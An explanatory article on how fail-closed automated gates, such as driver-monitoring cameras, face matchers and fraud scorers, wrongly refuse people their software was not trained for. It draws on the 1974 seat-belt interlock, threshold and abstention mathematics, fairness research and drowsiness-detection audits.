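# AI safety gates that fail closed on people they were not trained for

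## What a fail-closed gate is and whom it can shut out

An automated safety gate is a software check that a person must pass to get or keep using a service. Banks run gates on payments, phone apps on selfies and identity documents, websites on a visitor's apparent age, and carmakers on the driver's face. The filters that chatbot companies put in front of their models work the same way. No such check is right every time, so its designers must decide in advance what happens when the software errs or cannot tell. A gate fails closed if it then refuses the person, and fails open if it lets the person through.

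Failing closed is usually the cautious choice and often the right one. But software that learns from examples tends to be least certain about people who resemble few of those examples, so a refusal that designers meant as a rare precaution can block the same people every time they try. A fail-closed gate is "fail-exclusionary" if its wrongful refusals fall mainly on particular kinds of people.

### The five parts of a gate

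In July 2022 a Chinese technology blogger complained that his Xpeng car kept recording him as distracted because he has small eyes. CnEVPost reported that Xpeng gives each owner 100 "Smart Driving Points" and deducts some for risky behaviour during assisted driving. The blogger had lost three points on 26 June and another on 24 July, all for distraction. Shine quotes him asking whether "small-eyed people" did not deserve the feature. An owner who reaches zero must retake a safety test. He was far from zero, so the car had not yet refused him anything.

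Every gate, including this one, has five parts. *Capture* collects the raw evidence, here with a camera in the cabin. The *score* is the number that software computes from that evidence, such as how wide open the eyes are. The *threshold* is the score at which the gate switches from allowing to refusing. The *default when unsure* is how the gate treats a missing or ambiguous reading; in the blogger's case, it counted his narrow eyes against him. *Recovery* is how a person regains access after a refusal. Xpeng restores the points every 12 months, and an owner who has run out can regain them through the safety test.

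That recovery would do little for the blogger, whose eye shape would presumably trigger deductions again on the next drive after the safety test. A Xiaomi driver with the same complaint sometimes had more than 20 alerts in a trip, while his sister had none in the same car. According to Must Share News' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*, the company told him he could switch the monitoring off. Doing so would end the alerts but also remove whatever protection the monitoring gave him.

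### Failing closed and failing open

Engineers had to choose defaults long before machine learning. An electronic door lock, for example, must be either locked or unlocked when the power fails. The US National Institutes of Health's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) calls a lock "fail safe" if it is then unlocked and "fail secure" if it is then locked. "Safe" refers to people who may need to get through the door quickly, and "secure" refers to whatever is behind it.

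An NIH bulletin recommends fail-secure locks for most doors and requires them for animal research and biocontainment facilities. It also requires biocontainment doors to meet the rules on exits, so that people can escape a fire. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, part of the US workplace safety rules, generally requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside without keys, tools or special knowledge, and that the door have no device that could restrict escape if the device fails. A door can meet both requirements because a lock can work differently on each side. During a power cut, the laboratory door fails closed for people in the corridor but open for people inside.

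Railway signals fail closed for everyone. The US signalling regulations, eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, require safety circuits to follow the "closed circuit principle". Current flows when the track is clear and the equipment is intact, and any interruption puts the signal into its most restrictive condition. A train on the track, a broken rail and a snapped wire all stop the next train, so the circuit does not have to distinguish between them. Some of these stops are needless, and the regulations call a semaphore arm's position "false restrictive" when it is more restrictive than it should be.

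Railways can tolerate false stops for two reasons that do not apply to a gate that misreads faces. A stopped train delays all its passengers, and the regulations require the railroad to find out why a component failed and to repair or replace it "without undue delay". A camera that misreads one driver's eyes affects the same driver each time, and nobody looks for a cause because no component has failed.

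The safe setting also depends on the job. Raising a face matcher's threshold makes wrong matches rarer. At a locked door, this keeps impostors out. In a search for a wanted person, it protects bystanders from false accusation but makes the suspect more likely to go unnoticed. Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew this contrast in GCN (2018), a government technology magazine.

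### False rejection, false acceptance and lockout

A gate makes a false rejection when it refuses someone who should have passed, and a false acceptance when it passes someone or something it should have refused. Biometric studies tend to call a false rejection a false negative, because the software failed to find a match, while fraud studies call it a false positive, because the software raised a false alarm.

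For a given scoring method, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Many drowsiness detectors, for example, compute an "eye aspect ratio" from six points around the eye, roughly its height divided by its width, and treat a low value as a closed eye. The 2026 paper *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue* measured the ratio in 27 fully alert people and found that it was normally distributed, with a mean of 0.257 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Its detector used a fixed threshold of 0.23 for everybody, slightly above the 0.225 that an earlier study favoured. Other work, including *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection*, has used 0.2 and 0.3.

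The middle column of the table follows from those measurements and the normal curve. The right-hand column is only an illustration, which assumes that drowsy drivers' half-shut eyes average 0.19 with the same spread.

| Threshold | Alert readings taken for drowsy (false rejection) | Drowsy readings taken for alert (false acceptance, illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3% | 32% |
| 0.225 | 6% | 5% |
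| 0.23 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.30 | 98% | under 0.1% |

The threshold of 0.3 in the bottom row would be absurd for these 27 people. It presumably suits other cameras, software or faces, which is a reason to check a threshold before using it in a new setting.

The 10% in the row for 0.23 is a share of readings, not of drivers. A detector can wait for the eyes to stay shut for a while before it raises an alarm, which filters out most low readings if they come and go in everyone. But if they come from the anatomy of particular people, waiting does not help, and roughly one alert driver in ten is below the threshold with both eyes open. The paper says it expects some variation from facial structure, and it suggests personal thresholds for future versions.

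Face matching has the same trade-off. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that as the threshold rises, the rate of false matches falls toward zero and the rate of false non-matches rises toward one. Evaluators therefore fix one error rate and report the other. In results that Biometric Update covered in March 2026, a matcher from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs of the same person, at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. It ranked 112th in that category, among more than 350 algorithms submitted to the test.

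At that rate, a million genuine customers would produce about 10,800 false rejections on the first try. If each failure were purely chance, such as a blink or a blurred frame, about one customer in the million would still be rejected after three tries. If the cause is something lasting about the person or the document, most of the 10,800 will fail the second and third tries too. They then need a fallback, which is another way to pass, such as a human reviewer or an office visit. A lockout is a false rejection that neither retries nor the available fallback fixes. Such tests report an error rate per attempt, which does not show how many lockouts there are.

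### Three ways of being untrained for

A gate's designers may not have prepared for a person's group, for something particular to that person, or for the circumstances in which the check takes place. These cases have different remedies.

The familiar case is a group that is scarce in the training data. Yicai Global reported in 2022 that the small-eyes problem affected several car brands, and an engineer at one carmaker attributed it to facial types that the systems did not recognise. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, an audit published in November 2026 by the European research project ALFIE, tested six drowsiness detectors on about 2,000 images. It found gaps of 27 to 42 points, on a 100-point scale of detection performance, between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often the worst served.

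ALFIE adds that the Middle Eastern group was one of its largest, so too few examples cannot be the whole explanation. That holds for the test images, where the group's size makes a measurement fluke less likely, but the group could still have been scarce in the models' training data. The performance scale also combines missed drowsiness with false alarms, so the gaps do not measure false rejection alone. Still, an auditor who labels the images by group can find this kind of problem, and developers can try to fix it with more or better data.

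A failure is much harder to detect when it affects an individual with an unusual combination of traits rather than a whole group. Chang Yan, a car blogger with more than a million followers, said that the monitoring systems in most brands failed on him. Pandaily's *Autonomous Driving System Misjudges Small Eyes for Sleepy Eyes* reports that a General Motors engineer blamed the combination of his small eyes, the contours of his face, and his height, which gave the camera too steep an angle and too small a target. A table of error rates by ethnicity or sex would not have shown a failure caused by that combination. People with a facial difference or a rare disability are in the same position, usually without a large audience to hear their complaints. There may be too few people with any one condition for a test to yield a meaningful error rate, so more data is a weak remedy, and they depend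 much more on the fallback.

A gate can also shut someone out because of a setting that the system never saw, such as an old phone with a poor camera, a badly lit room, or an identity document from a country that the developers did not include. The person may be entirely ordinary. Nissan's owner's manual for the 2025 Leaf warns that the car's driver monitoring may fail with some sunglasses, a face mask, a hat, eyeliner or piercings around the eyes, and when the driver squints against the sun. Most of these are temporary or removable, so a second try under better conditions can work. But a setting that a person cannot change has much the same effect as a trait. The manual also lists eye patches, which some drivers wear permanently, and some people cannot afford to replace an old phone.

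### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Most American cars of the 1974 model year had a fail-closed gate that used no machine learning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted automatic protection such as air bags, and as a stopgap it let carmakers comply with its crash rules by fitting a seat-belt ignition interlock. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), sensors detected whether someone was sitting in a front seat and whether that seat's belt was fastened, and the engine would not start unless the person had sat down first and then buckled the belt. The order mattered because owners had defeated earlier warning buzzers by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

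NHTSA introduced the interlock with very little testing. *Buckling Up* found only one agency-funded study from before the rule. That study, on rental cars, showed no significant difference in belt use between drivers with an interlock and drivers with a buzzer. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect whichever system they had if it were in their own car.

The interlock raised belt use at first, but the effect wore off. A 1975 survey by Robertson at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (Federal Register, 2013) cites a field study in which belt use in 1974 cars fell from 64% in February to 41% in November, as parts failed and drivers learned to bypass the system. Only 54% of the owners interviewed said they had not defeated the interlock.

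Some refusals were clearly wrong. A sales letter for a $4.98 bypass gadget claimed that a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could pass for an unbelted person. The letter reached NHTSA in the spring of 1974, and Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, called it "reprehensible". The seller had an obvious interest in making the claim, but it fits a sensor that detects only that something is on the seat.

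The interlock could also shut out a person who fit no group. In September 1973 L. E. Haight, an attorney, wrote that a seat belt greatly aggravated the bursitis in his hips, and asked whether a medical certificate could get him an exception. Without an exception, he expected to travel little by car. Dyson (1973), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, replied for the agency that the law bound carmakers and dealers, so Haight was free to disconnect the device himself. Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, told another correspondent much the same about owners with a "physical incapacity". This was a decent outcome for Haight but a crude recovery path, because it was open to every owner regardless of medical need and it removed the check permanently.

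TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House, impressed by the volume and vehemence of mailed complaints, voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. President Ford signed the repeal into law in October 1974. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

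Neither of Ford's phrases mentions grocery bags or bursitis. In the interviews that NHTSA cites, 59% of all owners viewed the interlock unfavourably, compared with 87% of those who did not use belts. So much of the anger probably came from people whom the device refused correctly and who objected to a machine enforcing the rule, although the wrongful refusals gave them better arguments.

After the backlash, NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement on 29 October 1974, and the new law also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. When researchers later observed rental-car drivers in Phoenix, 13.1% of those with the new short reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. In 2012, Congress let NHTSA accept interlocks again as one way of meeting its standards. BMW promptly petitioned for that option, but the agency refused in 2013, partly because it could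 not tell whether drivers would accept the device this time. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring interlocks.

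## Why uncertainty turns into refusal for some groups more than others

The 1974 interlock detected only whether a seat belt was fastened. A gate that learns from examples usually produces an estimate, such as a 4% probability that a payment is fraudulent, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept. The standard method weighs the harm of wrongly refusing someone against the harm of wrongly approving someone, and it can justify refusing people who are very probably innocent. Whether those people come mostly from particular groups depends on how scores differ between groups and on what the gate does when its estimate is uncertain.

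### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_a the cost of a false acceptance and C_r the cost of a false rejection. Allowing the case has an expected cost of p × C_a. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r. Refusal is cheaper when p × C_a is greater than (1 − p) × C_r, which rearranges to:

p > C_r / (C_a + C_r)

If a false acceptance and a false refusal are equally bad, the gate's threshold for refusing someone is a 50% risk of harm. If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and out of every 100 people with a 6% risk, the gate turns away 94 harmless ones to stop 6 harmful ones.

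*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives card payments as an example. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. For a $1,000 payment, C_r is then $40 (the $20 of annoyance plus $20 of lost earnings) and C_a is $1,020. The threshold is 40/1,060, or 3.8%, so the bank should refuse a payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $100 payment, the threshold is 15.5%. Both thresholds would be higher if the formula counted the customer's cost of being refused as well as the bank's costs.

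The formula treats any two people with the same p alike, so any difference between groups must come from the estimate of p. If the model can tell nothing about a payment, the correct p is the overall rate of fraud, perhaps one in a thousand, and the payment should pass easily. But because fraud is rare, developers often rebalance the training data to contain as many fraudulent payments as legitimate ones, and a model trained that way gives the same payment a p of about 50%. Elkan derives a correction that brings the 50% back down to 0.1%. If the developers skip it, the bank refuses every payment that the model can tell nothing about.

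A face matcher can produce the same result more directly. Its score measures resemblance, so a blurred photo or an unfamiliar kind of face gets a low score no matter how rare impostors are.

### When "abstain" means "deny"

Some classifiers can abstain instead of choosing a label. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for a setting where the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c, which is less than one half, for abstaining. The expected penalty for answering is the probability that the best guess is wrong, so the classifier should abstain whenever that probability is c or more. Suppose c = 0.2, there are two possible labels, and p is the probability that the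 input is harmful. The classifier then answers "harmless" if p is below 0.2, answers "harmful" if p is above 0.8, and abstains in between.

The loss from abstaining can be that low only if somebody else then handles the case properly. At a fail-closed gate with no reviewer, abstaining means denying, so the gate also refuses everyone in the middle band. For a person with p = 0.3, allowing them has an expected loss of 0.3, so Chow's rule is to abstain at a loss of 0.2. But if abstaining means denying them, the expected loss is 0.7, because seven in ten such people are harmless.

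The effective threshold has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. By the cost formula, 0.2 is right if a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, but the designer originally treated them as equally bad. The mismatch grows as c, the penalty for abstaining, gets smaller. A company with fast, inexpensive reviewers might reasonably set c at 0.05 and send them every case between 5% and 95%. If it later removes the reviewers without changing the software, it will refuse everyone above 5%.

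Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), describes the rule as inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in any trained gate.

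### One threshold, two groups

A hypothetical gate gives each user a score, where a higher score means stronger evidence that the user is genuine, and refuses anyone below a threshold. Genuine users in group A score 2 on average, while those in group B score 1, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Genuine A users refused | Genuine B users refused | Gap | Ratio |
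|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 points | 4.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 3.2 |

When the company raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5, the gate wrongly refuses 44 more of every 1,000 genuine users in group A and 150 more in group B. The gap between the groups widens, but the ratio shrinks, so the company could truthfully announce that B users used to be seven times as likely as A users to be wrongly refused and are now less than five times as likely.

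Group B could have the same refusal rate even if its average score matched A's. If B's scores averaged 2, as A's do, but had a standard deviation of 2, the gate would again refuse 15.9% of the group at a threshold of 0. The scores might vary this much because the model is erratic on faces that were rare in its training data. Retries would help only if the variation is between one person's attempts and not between people.

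### What abstention does to accuracy

Later research on this problem in real models largely builds on Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In selective classification, a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and its coverage is the share of cases that it answers. The study used five datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts:

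- photos of people, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut was gender
- online comments, where the task was to spot toxicity and the shortcut was a mention of Christianity
- photos of birds, where the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut was the background
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lung and the shortcut was a chest tube or other device
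- pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other and the shortcut was negation words

Jones and colleagues grouped examples by each combination of correct label and shortcut. One group was patients who had fluid around the lung but no device. A model that uses the device as a shortcut will miss these patients, who may not have had any treatment yet.

As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-off groups did much less well. When the model answered only half of the sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On the hair-colour photos, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model was more often wrong about those people when it was more confident. The results on the other three datasets were mixed.

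A model's margin on a case is its confidence if it is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold of 1, the model abstains on every case whose margin is between −1 and 1. It gets the cases above 1 right and the cases below −1 wrong. Abstaining therefore removes the middle of the distribution of margins, and accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how many are above 1 and how many are below −1.

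Suppose margins in one group follow a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is correct on 84% of cases in this group if it answers them all. If it abstains when its confidence is below 1, it is correct on 96% of the cases it answers. In a second group with the same spread but a mean of −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative curve never bends upwards to the left of the mean. The normal distribution is one example. For such distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

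A group can fall behind even if its accuracy starts above 50%. The study compared each model with an imaginary reference that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing which cases to answer. If two groups' margin distributions have the same log-concave shape but one is shifted lower, the group with lower margins never does better than it would under the reference, at any threshold.

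### The coverage gap

All of these results concern accuracy on the cases a model answers, but a fail-closed gate harms the people whose cases it does not answer. A gate could answer only a tenth of the cases from group B, get them all right, and show no accuracy problem while refusing the other nine-tenths. Jones and colleagues plotted coverage for each group but left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

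*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) defines the coverage gap as overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. It proves that the gap is zero at every threshold only if scores are statistically independent of group. A gate that treats groups equally at one threshold may therefore stop doing so when somebody adjusts the threshold.

The tests used three models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. On the bird photos, with thresholds meant to let the models answer 80% of cases, the common confidence score (the best label's lead over the runner-up) produced coverage gaps of 13 to 22 points. Using the best label's own score instead reduced the gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but errors among the answered cases rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, which shows objects in different surroundings, the same switch raised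 errors in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points and did not shrink the coverage gap for one of the three models.

The groups in these tests are image backgrounds, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about people. But the tests show that irrelevant surroundings can affect whether a model answers. When the researchers pasted the same bird onto new backgrounds, swapping land for water changed the model's confidence 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as swapping in a different scene of the same type.

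They also point out that adding random noise to the scores can narrow a coverage gap, since random refusals fall on every group equally. So they check whether a new score does better than noise, and for one model on the second dataset, it did not.

Coverage is an imperfect measure for a gate because it includes people the gate should refuse and counts a confident wrongful refusal as an answer. The table for groups A and B avoids both problems by counting only genuine users.

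### Unequal uncertainty and UK equality law

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that advises a human, such as a loan officer. When the model's confidence is low, "selective abstention" hides its prediction from the officer, while "selective friction" shows the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. The paper contains no experiment and instead uses hypothetical cases, including loan applications and predictions of reoffending.

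Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction, with reservations. They worry most that an officer will see an uncertain prediction in the applicant's favour and overrule it. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. They acknowledge that whether warnings lead to fairer decisions than abstention is an open empirical question.

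Sargeant and colleagues base their legal argument on the UK's Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A confidence threshold probably does not qualify, because low confidence has many causes and is only loosely connected to any one characteristic. Indirect discrimination is more plausible, since it covers a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. They argue that abstention can put people at such a disadvantage by sending them into a slower and less consistent process, and that it is harder to justify because milder alternatives exist.

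The disadvantage is plainer at a fail-closed gate, because the person is refused and not just given a slower decision. The operator could still try to justify that disadvantage by the harm the gate prevents. The Act would not help someone refused only because their phone is old.

### What the proposed repairs equalise

More training data could raise group B's average score, but only if scarce data is what lowered it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of selective classifiers into five parts: noise in the evidence itself, a model too limited for the task, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, statistical noise, and changes between testing and use. More data mainly reduces statistical noise, and it can help with changes in use if it comes from the new setting. It cannot recover detail that a poor camera never recorded.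 The extra data also often has to come from the people the gate already serves badly.

Jones and colleagues tried group-robust training, which minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. When the resulting models answered everything, their accuracy was much more similar across groups. As they abstained more, accuracy in the worst group now rose at about the same rate as under the group-blind reference, although small gaps remained for the birds and the X-rays. The method requires a group label for every training example and does not directly control how often the model answers for each group.

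A designer can control that by giving each group its own threshold. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, devised a method that adjusts an existing classifier so that it decides a chosen share of cases in each group and, among those cases, makes favourable decisions at the same rate for every group. They assume that whoever handles the undecided cases does so accurately and fairly, and they warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption. They also suggest abstaining more often for disadvantaged groups to give them more human attention. If a gate treats abstention as refusal, following that suggestion would refuse more of the people it is meant to help.

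Setting a separate, lower threshold for B also makes the gate less secure. Suppose impostors score −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, whichever group they imitate. A threshold of 0 lets through 15.9% of them. To refuse only 2.3% of genuine B users, the same rate as for A, B's threshold would have to drop to −1, which would let in half of the impostors posing as B users. Raising A's threshold to 1 instead would equalise the refusal rates at 15.9%, but only by refusing more genuine A users, while B's rate stayed the same.

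The gate would also need to know each user's group. Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among the milder alternatives to abstention, but they warned in the 2025 version of their paper that explicitly treating people differently by group may itself be direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows anyone to justify.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer measures how poorly the true answer fits the model's output on examples the model did not train on, then picks a cut-off that about 95% of those true answers meet. For a new case, the set includes every answer that meets the cut-off. If new cases resemble the earlier examples, the set will contain the true answer at least 95% of the time. Papers on conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage" too, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier decides.

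The 95% is an average over everyone, so it can hide a group whose sets are often wrong. "Mondrian" calibration handles this by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But a set can satisfy the guarantee by being large, and *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a set of two answers and a set of eight can be equally valid but create very different amounts of work for a reviewer. At a gate, the large set contains both "genuine" and "impostor".

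Suppose the impostors are the same as before and the developer calibrates the sets to contain the correct label for 95% of genuine users and 95% of impostors in each group. A fail-closed gate admits only people whose set contains "genuine" alone. It refuses 9% of genuine users in group A and 36% in group B, even though both groups have the same 95% guarantee.

*Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes randomised trials in which participants used prediction sets to help them make decisions. Equalising the coverage guarantee across groups caused unequal results, while equalising the size of the sets was associated with smaller disparities.

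Equal guarantees for broad groups can also hide differences within them. Gao and colleagues give the example of sets that are equally reliable for women and men overall but not within particular occupations. Their method shifts reliability between such subgroups while keeping the guarantee for each broad group, and they derive a limit on how much it can achieve.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) goes further and checks every subgroup that the data can define. If a subgroup is too small to judge on its own, the method relies on the larger groups that contain it, and it abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This spares small subgroups from automatic refusal, but it could misjudge a person who differs from the larger group in a way that affects the decision.

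None of these repairs reliably helps a person who belongs to no measured group. If a scar keeps one genuine A user's scores close to −1, the gate refuses this person on nearly every attempt, yet the 2.3% figure for group A remains correct. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) says that a guarantee for each individual would need assumptions that often fail in practice, and instead uses software to find the groups that need protection. This method could find a group that nobody had thought to label, but only if the data contains enough similar people to form one. The car blogger Chang Yan, with his unusual combination of traits, might not have been similar enough to anyone.

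## Driver monitoring that mistakes a face for a sleeping one

Driver-monitoring systems estimate whether the person at the wheel is awake and watching the road. Carmakers increasingly use a camera for this, and usually measure drowsiness by how far the driver's eyes are open. Eye opening varies with anatomy as well as tiredness, so the software can misclassify the same alert driver as drowsy on every trip. In most cars this causes an unwanted alarm, but a few systems already do more, and a planned US rule would require new cars to prevent or limit driving by anyone they classify as impaired.

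### From infrared light to an alarm

The camera usually sits near the steering wheel or the central screen, beside infrared lamps that light the driver's face at night without dazzling them. Software finds the face in each frame and places points called landmarks on it, including the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. It then measures how open the eyes are and triggers an alarm or another response if they stay nearly shut for longer than a set limit.

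In the formula for the eye aspect ratio (EAR), landmarks p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye, p2 and p3 are on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 are below them on the lower lid. Each pair of bars stands for a distance:

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 × |p1 − p4|)

An eye 30 pixels wide, with 9 pixels between the lids at both measuring points, has a ratio of 18/60, or 0.30. If the software places the upper-lid landmarks two pixels too low, the same eye scores 0.23. Landmark errors can also make the ratio too high. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that landmark models are less accurate for some racial backgrounds and for people with facial hair, and focuses mainly on the risk that they will miss real drowsiness.

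One low reading may only be a blink. The traditional way to allow for blinks is PERCLOS, the percentage of time in a window, often a minute or more, that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil:

PERCLOS = 100 × (time with eyes at least 80% closed) / (length of the window)

A driver whose eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds of a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. Simple camera systems often approximate PERCLOS by counting the frames in which the EAR is below a cut-off.

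### One cut-off for everyone, or one for each driver

Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and a driver's open eyes measure 0.19. The system counts the eyes as closed in every frame, so PERCLOS is 100% and the driver appears asleep from the start of the trip.

Suppose the software measures the driver's eyes for the first minute and sets the cut-off at 60% of that baseline. A driver whose open eyes measure 0.19 gets a cut-off of 0.114, so those eyes easily count as open. A driver whose eyes measure 0.30 gets a cut-off of 0.18. *Comprehnsive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning System* (Balasubrahmanyan and Badusha, 2026) describes a system that learns a reference ratio and adapts its threshold to the driver in this way.

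A personal baseline is reliable only if the driver is alert when the software records it. A driver whose eyes normally measure 0.30 might get in after a night shift with lids already drooping to 0.21. The cut-off would then be 0.126 instead of 0.18. If the lids later sank to 0.14, less than half their normal opening, the software would still count the eyes as open. A method that prevents a false rejection for one driver can therefore cause a false acceptance for another who needs the warning.

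The designer could treat any baseline below 0.25 as implausible and use 0.25 instead. That would raise the exhausted driver's cut-off to 0.15, enough to catch the drooping lids. But the driver whose open eyes measure 0.19 would get the same cut-off, and the system would mistake a slight squint for closed eyes.

Reusing a baseline from earlier trips would be better, but the car would then have to know who is driving. Subaru's DriverFocus system already recognises registered drivers by face, to set their seat and mirrors. European carmakers have less freedom. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, quotes EU rules that require drowsiness warnings to work without facial recognition and forbid distraction-warning systems to identify the driver. A carmaker would presumably have to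 let drivers choose a profile by hand or measure a new baseline on every trip, even if the driver is already tired.

### The complaints of 2022 and later

The Xpeng owner with small eyes lost points that Carscoops compares to those on a driving licence, though losing them has no legal consequences. The car blogger Chang Yan reported the same problem in cars from General Motors, Voyah and Nio. His Voyah Free even blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake, according to Yicai Global.

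Chang blamed algorithms based mainly on European and American faces, and pointed out that some of the cars came from those regions. That can't fully explain the problem, because Xpeng, Voyah and Nio are all Chinese, although they may have bought software from foreign suppliers. Xpeng said it was addressing the complaint, and Nio said it was looking for improvements.

It is hard to tell from these cases how common the problem was. Only 543,300 new cars in China, about 2.7% of the total, had driver monitoring in 2021, so few people could have complained. But the problem continued after 2022, since a Xiaomi customer had the same complaint and Xiaomi did not start selling cars until 2024.

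### What a small audit can prove

Grzelak and Brandao (2021), in *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, carried out an early audit of the kind these complaints warrant. They tested a published model that estimates drowsiness from the length, size, speed and frequency of blinks. Its data came from 60 people, 51 of them men. Participants filmed themselves for about ten minutes in each of three states: alert, "low vigilant" and drowsy, and they judged their own states. The public data did not include ethnicity labels, so Grzelak and Brandao assigned people to ethnic groups by watching the videos. Their totals matched the published counts.

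The table gives results from the version of the test that kept training and test data properly apart.

| Group | People | Videos classified correctly | "Low vigilant" videos classified as drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 10 | 66.7% | 20% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 66.7% | 20% |
| East Asian | 7 | 66.7% | 43% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 56.7% | 66% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 50.0% | 88% |

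The model was biased towards "drowsy" for the last two groups, but only when people were already somewhat tired. In this version of the test, it classified none of the alert videos from either group as drowsy. A gate that refused only "drowsy" drivers would have stopped many somewhat tired people in these groups and none of the fully alert ones. In the looser version, which chose models by their test results, it misread one of the eight alert Middle Eastern subjects.

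With groups this small, one person can change a result a lot. The 17-point gap in accuracy between the Caucasian and Middle Eastern groups comes from 20 correct videos out of 30 and 12 out of 24. A rough 95% interval for that gap runs from about 9 points in favor of the Middle Eastern group to 43 points in favor of the Caucasian group. The difference in the last column, seven people out of eight against two out of ten, is less likely to be due to chance, though it is the most striking of many comparisons.

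The audit also tested the model on groups left out of its training data. Accuracy for East Asian subjects fell from 66.7% to 47.6%, a drop of four videos out of 21. Grzelak and Brandao conclude that the model generalises poorly to groups it wasn't trained on. Yet accuracy for Middle Eastern subjects rose to 62.5% when they were left out, so absence from the data doesn't explain that group's poor results. The researchers looked through the men's videos for other causes and found that 24 men had heavy facial hair, shade over the eyes or dark skin, and that men often touched their faces and beards.

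ALFIE's later audit also found Middle Eastern drivers among the worst served, but it used images, which are a poor test of how long someone's eyes stay shut. Neither audit tested finished cars. Deans and colleagues found no published evaluation that used a standard accuracy test on commercial systems, so a buyer with narrow eyes has no way to compare makes.

### What the vehicle rules require

All new cars in the EU have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. As Deans and colleagues explain, the drowsiness rule lets carmakers infer tiredness from steering rather than the eyes, which avoids the problem of eye shape. The car must warn the driver by level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, the level at which a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. The carmaker has to validate the system on at least ten people,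 a group that could easily include nobody with narrow eyes.

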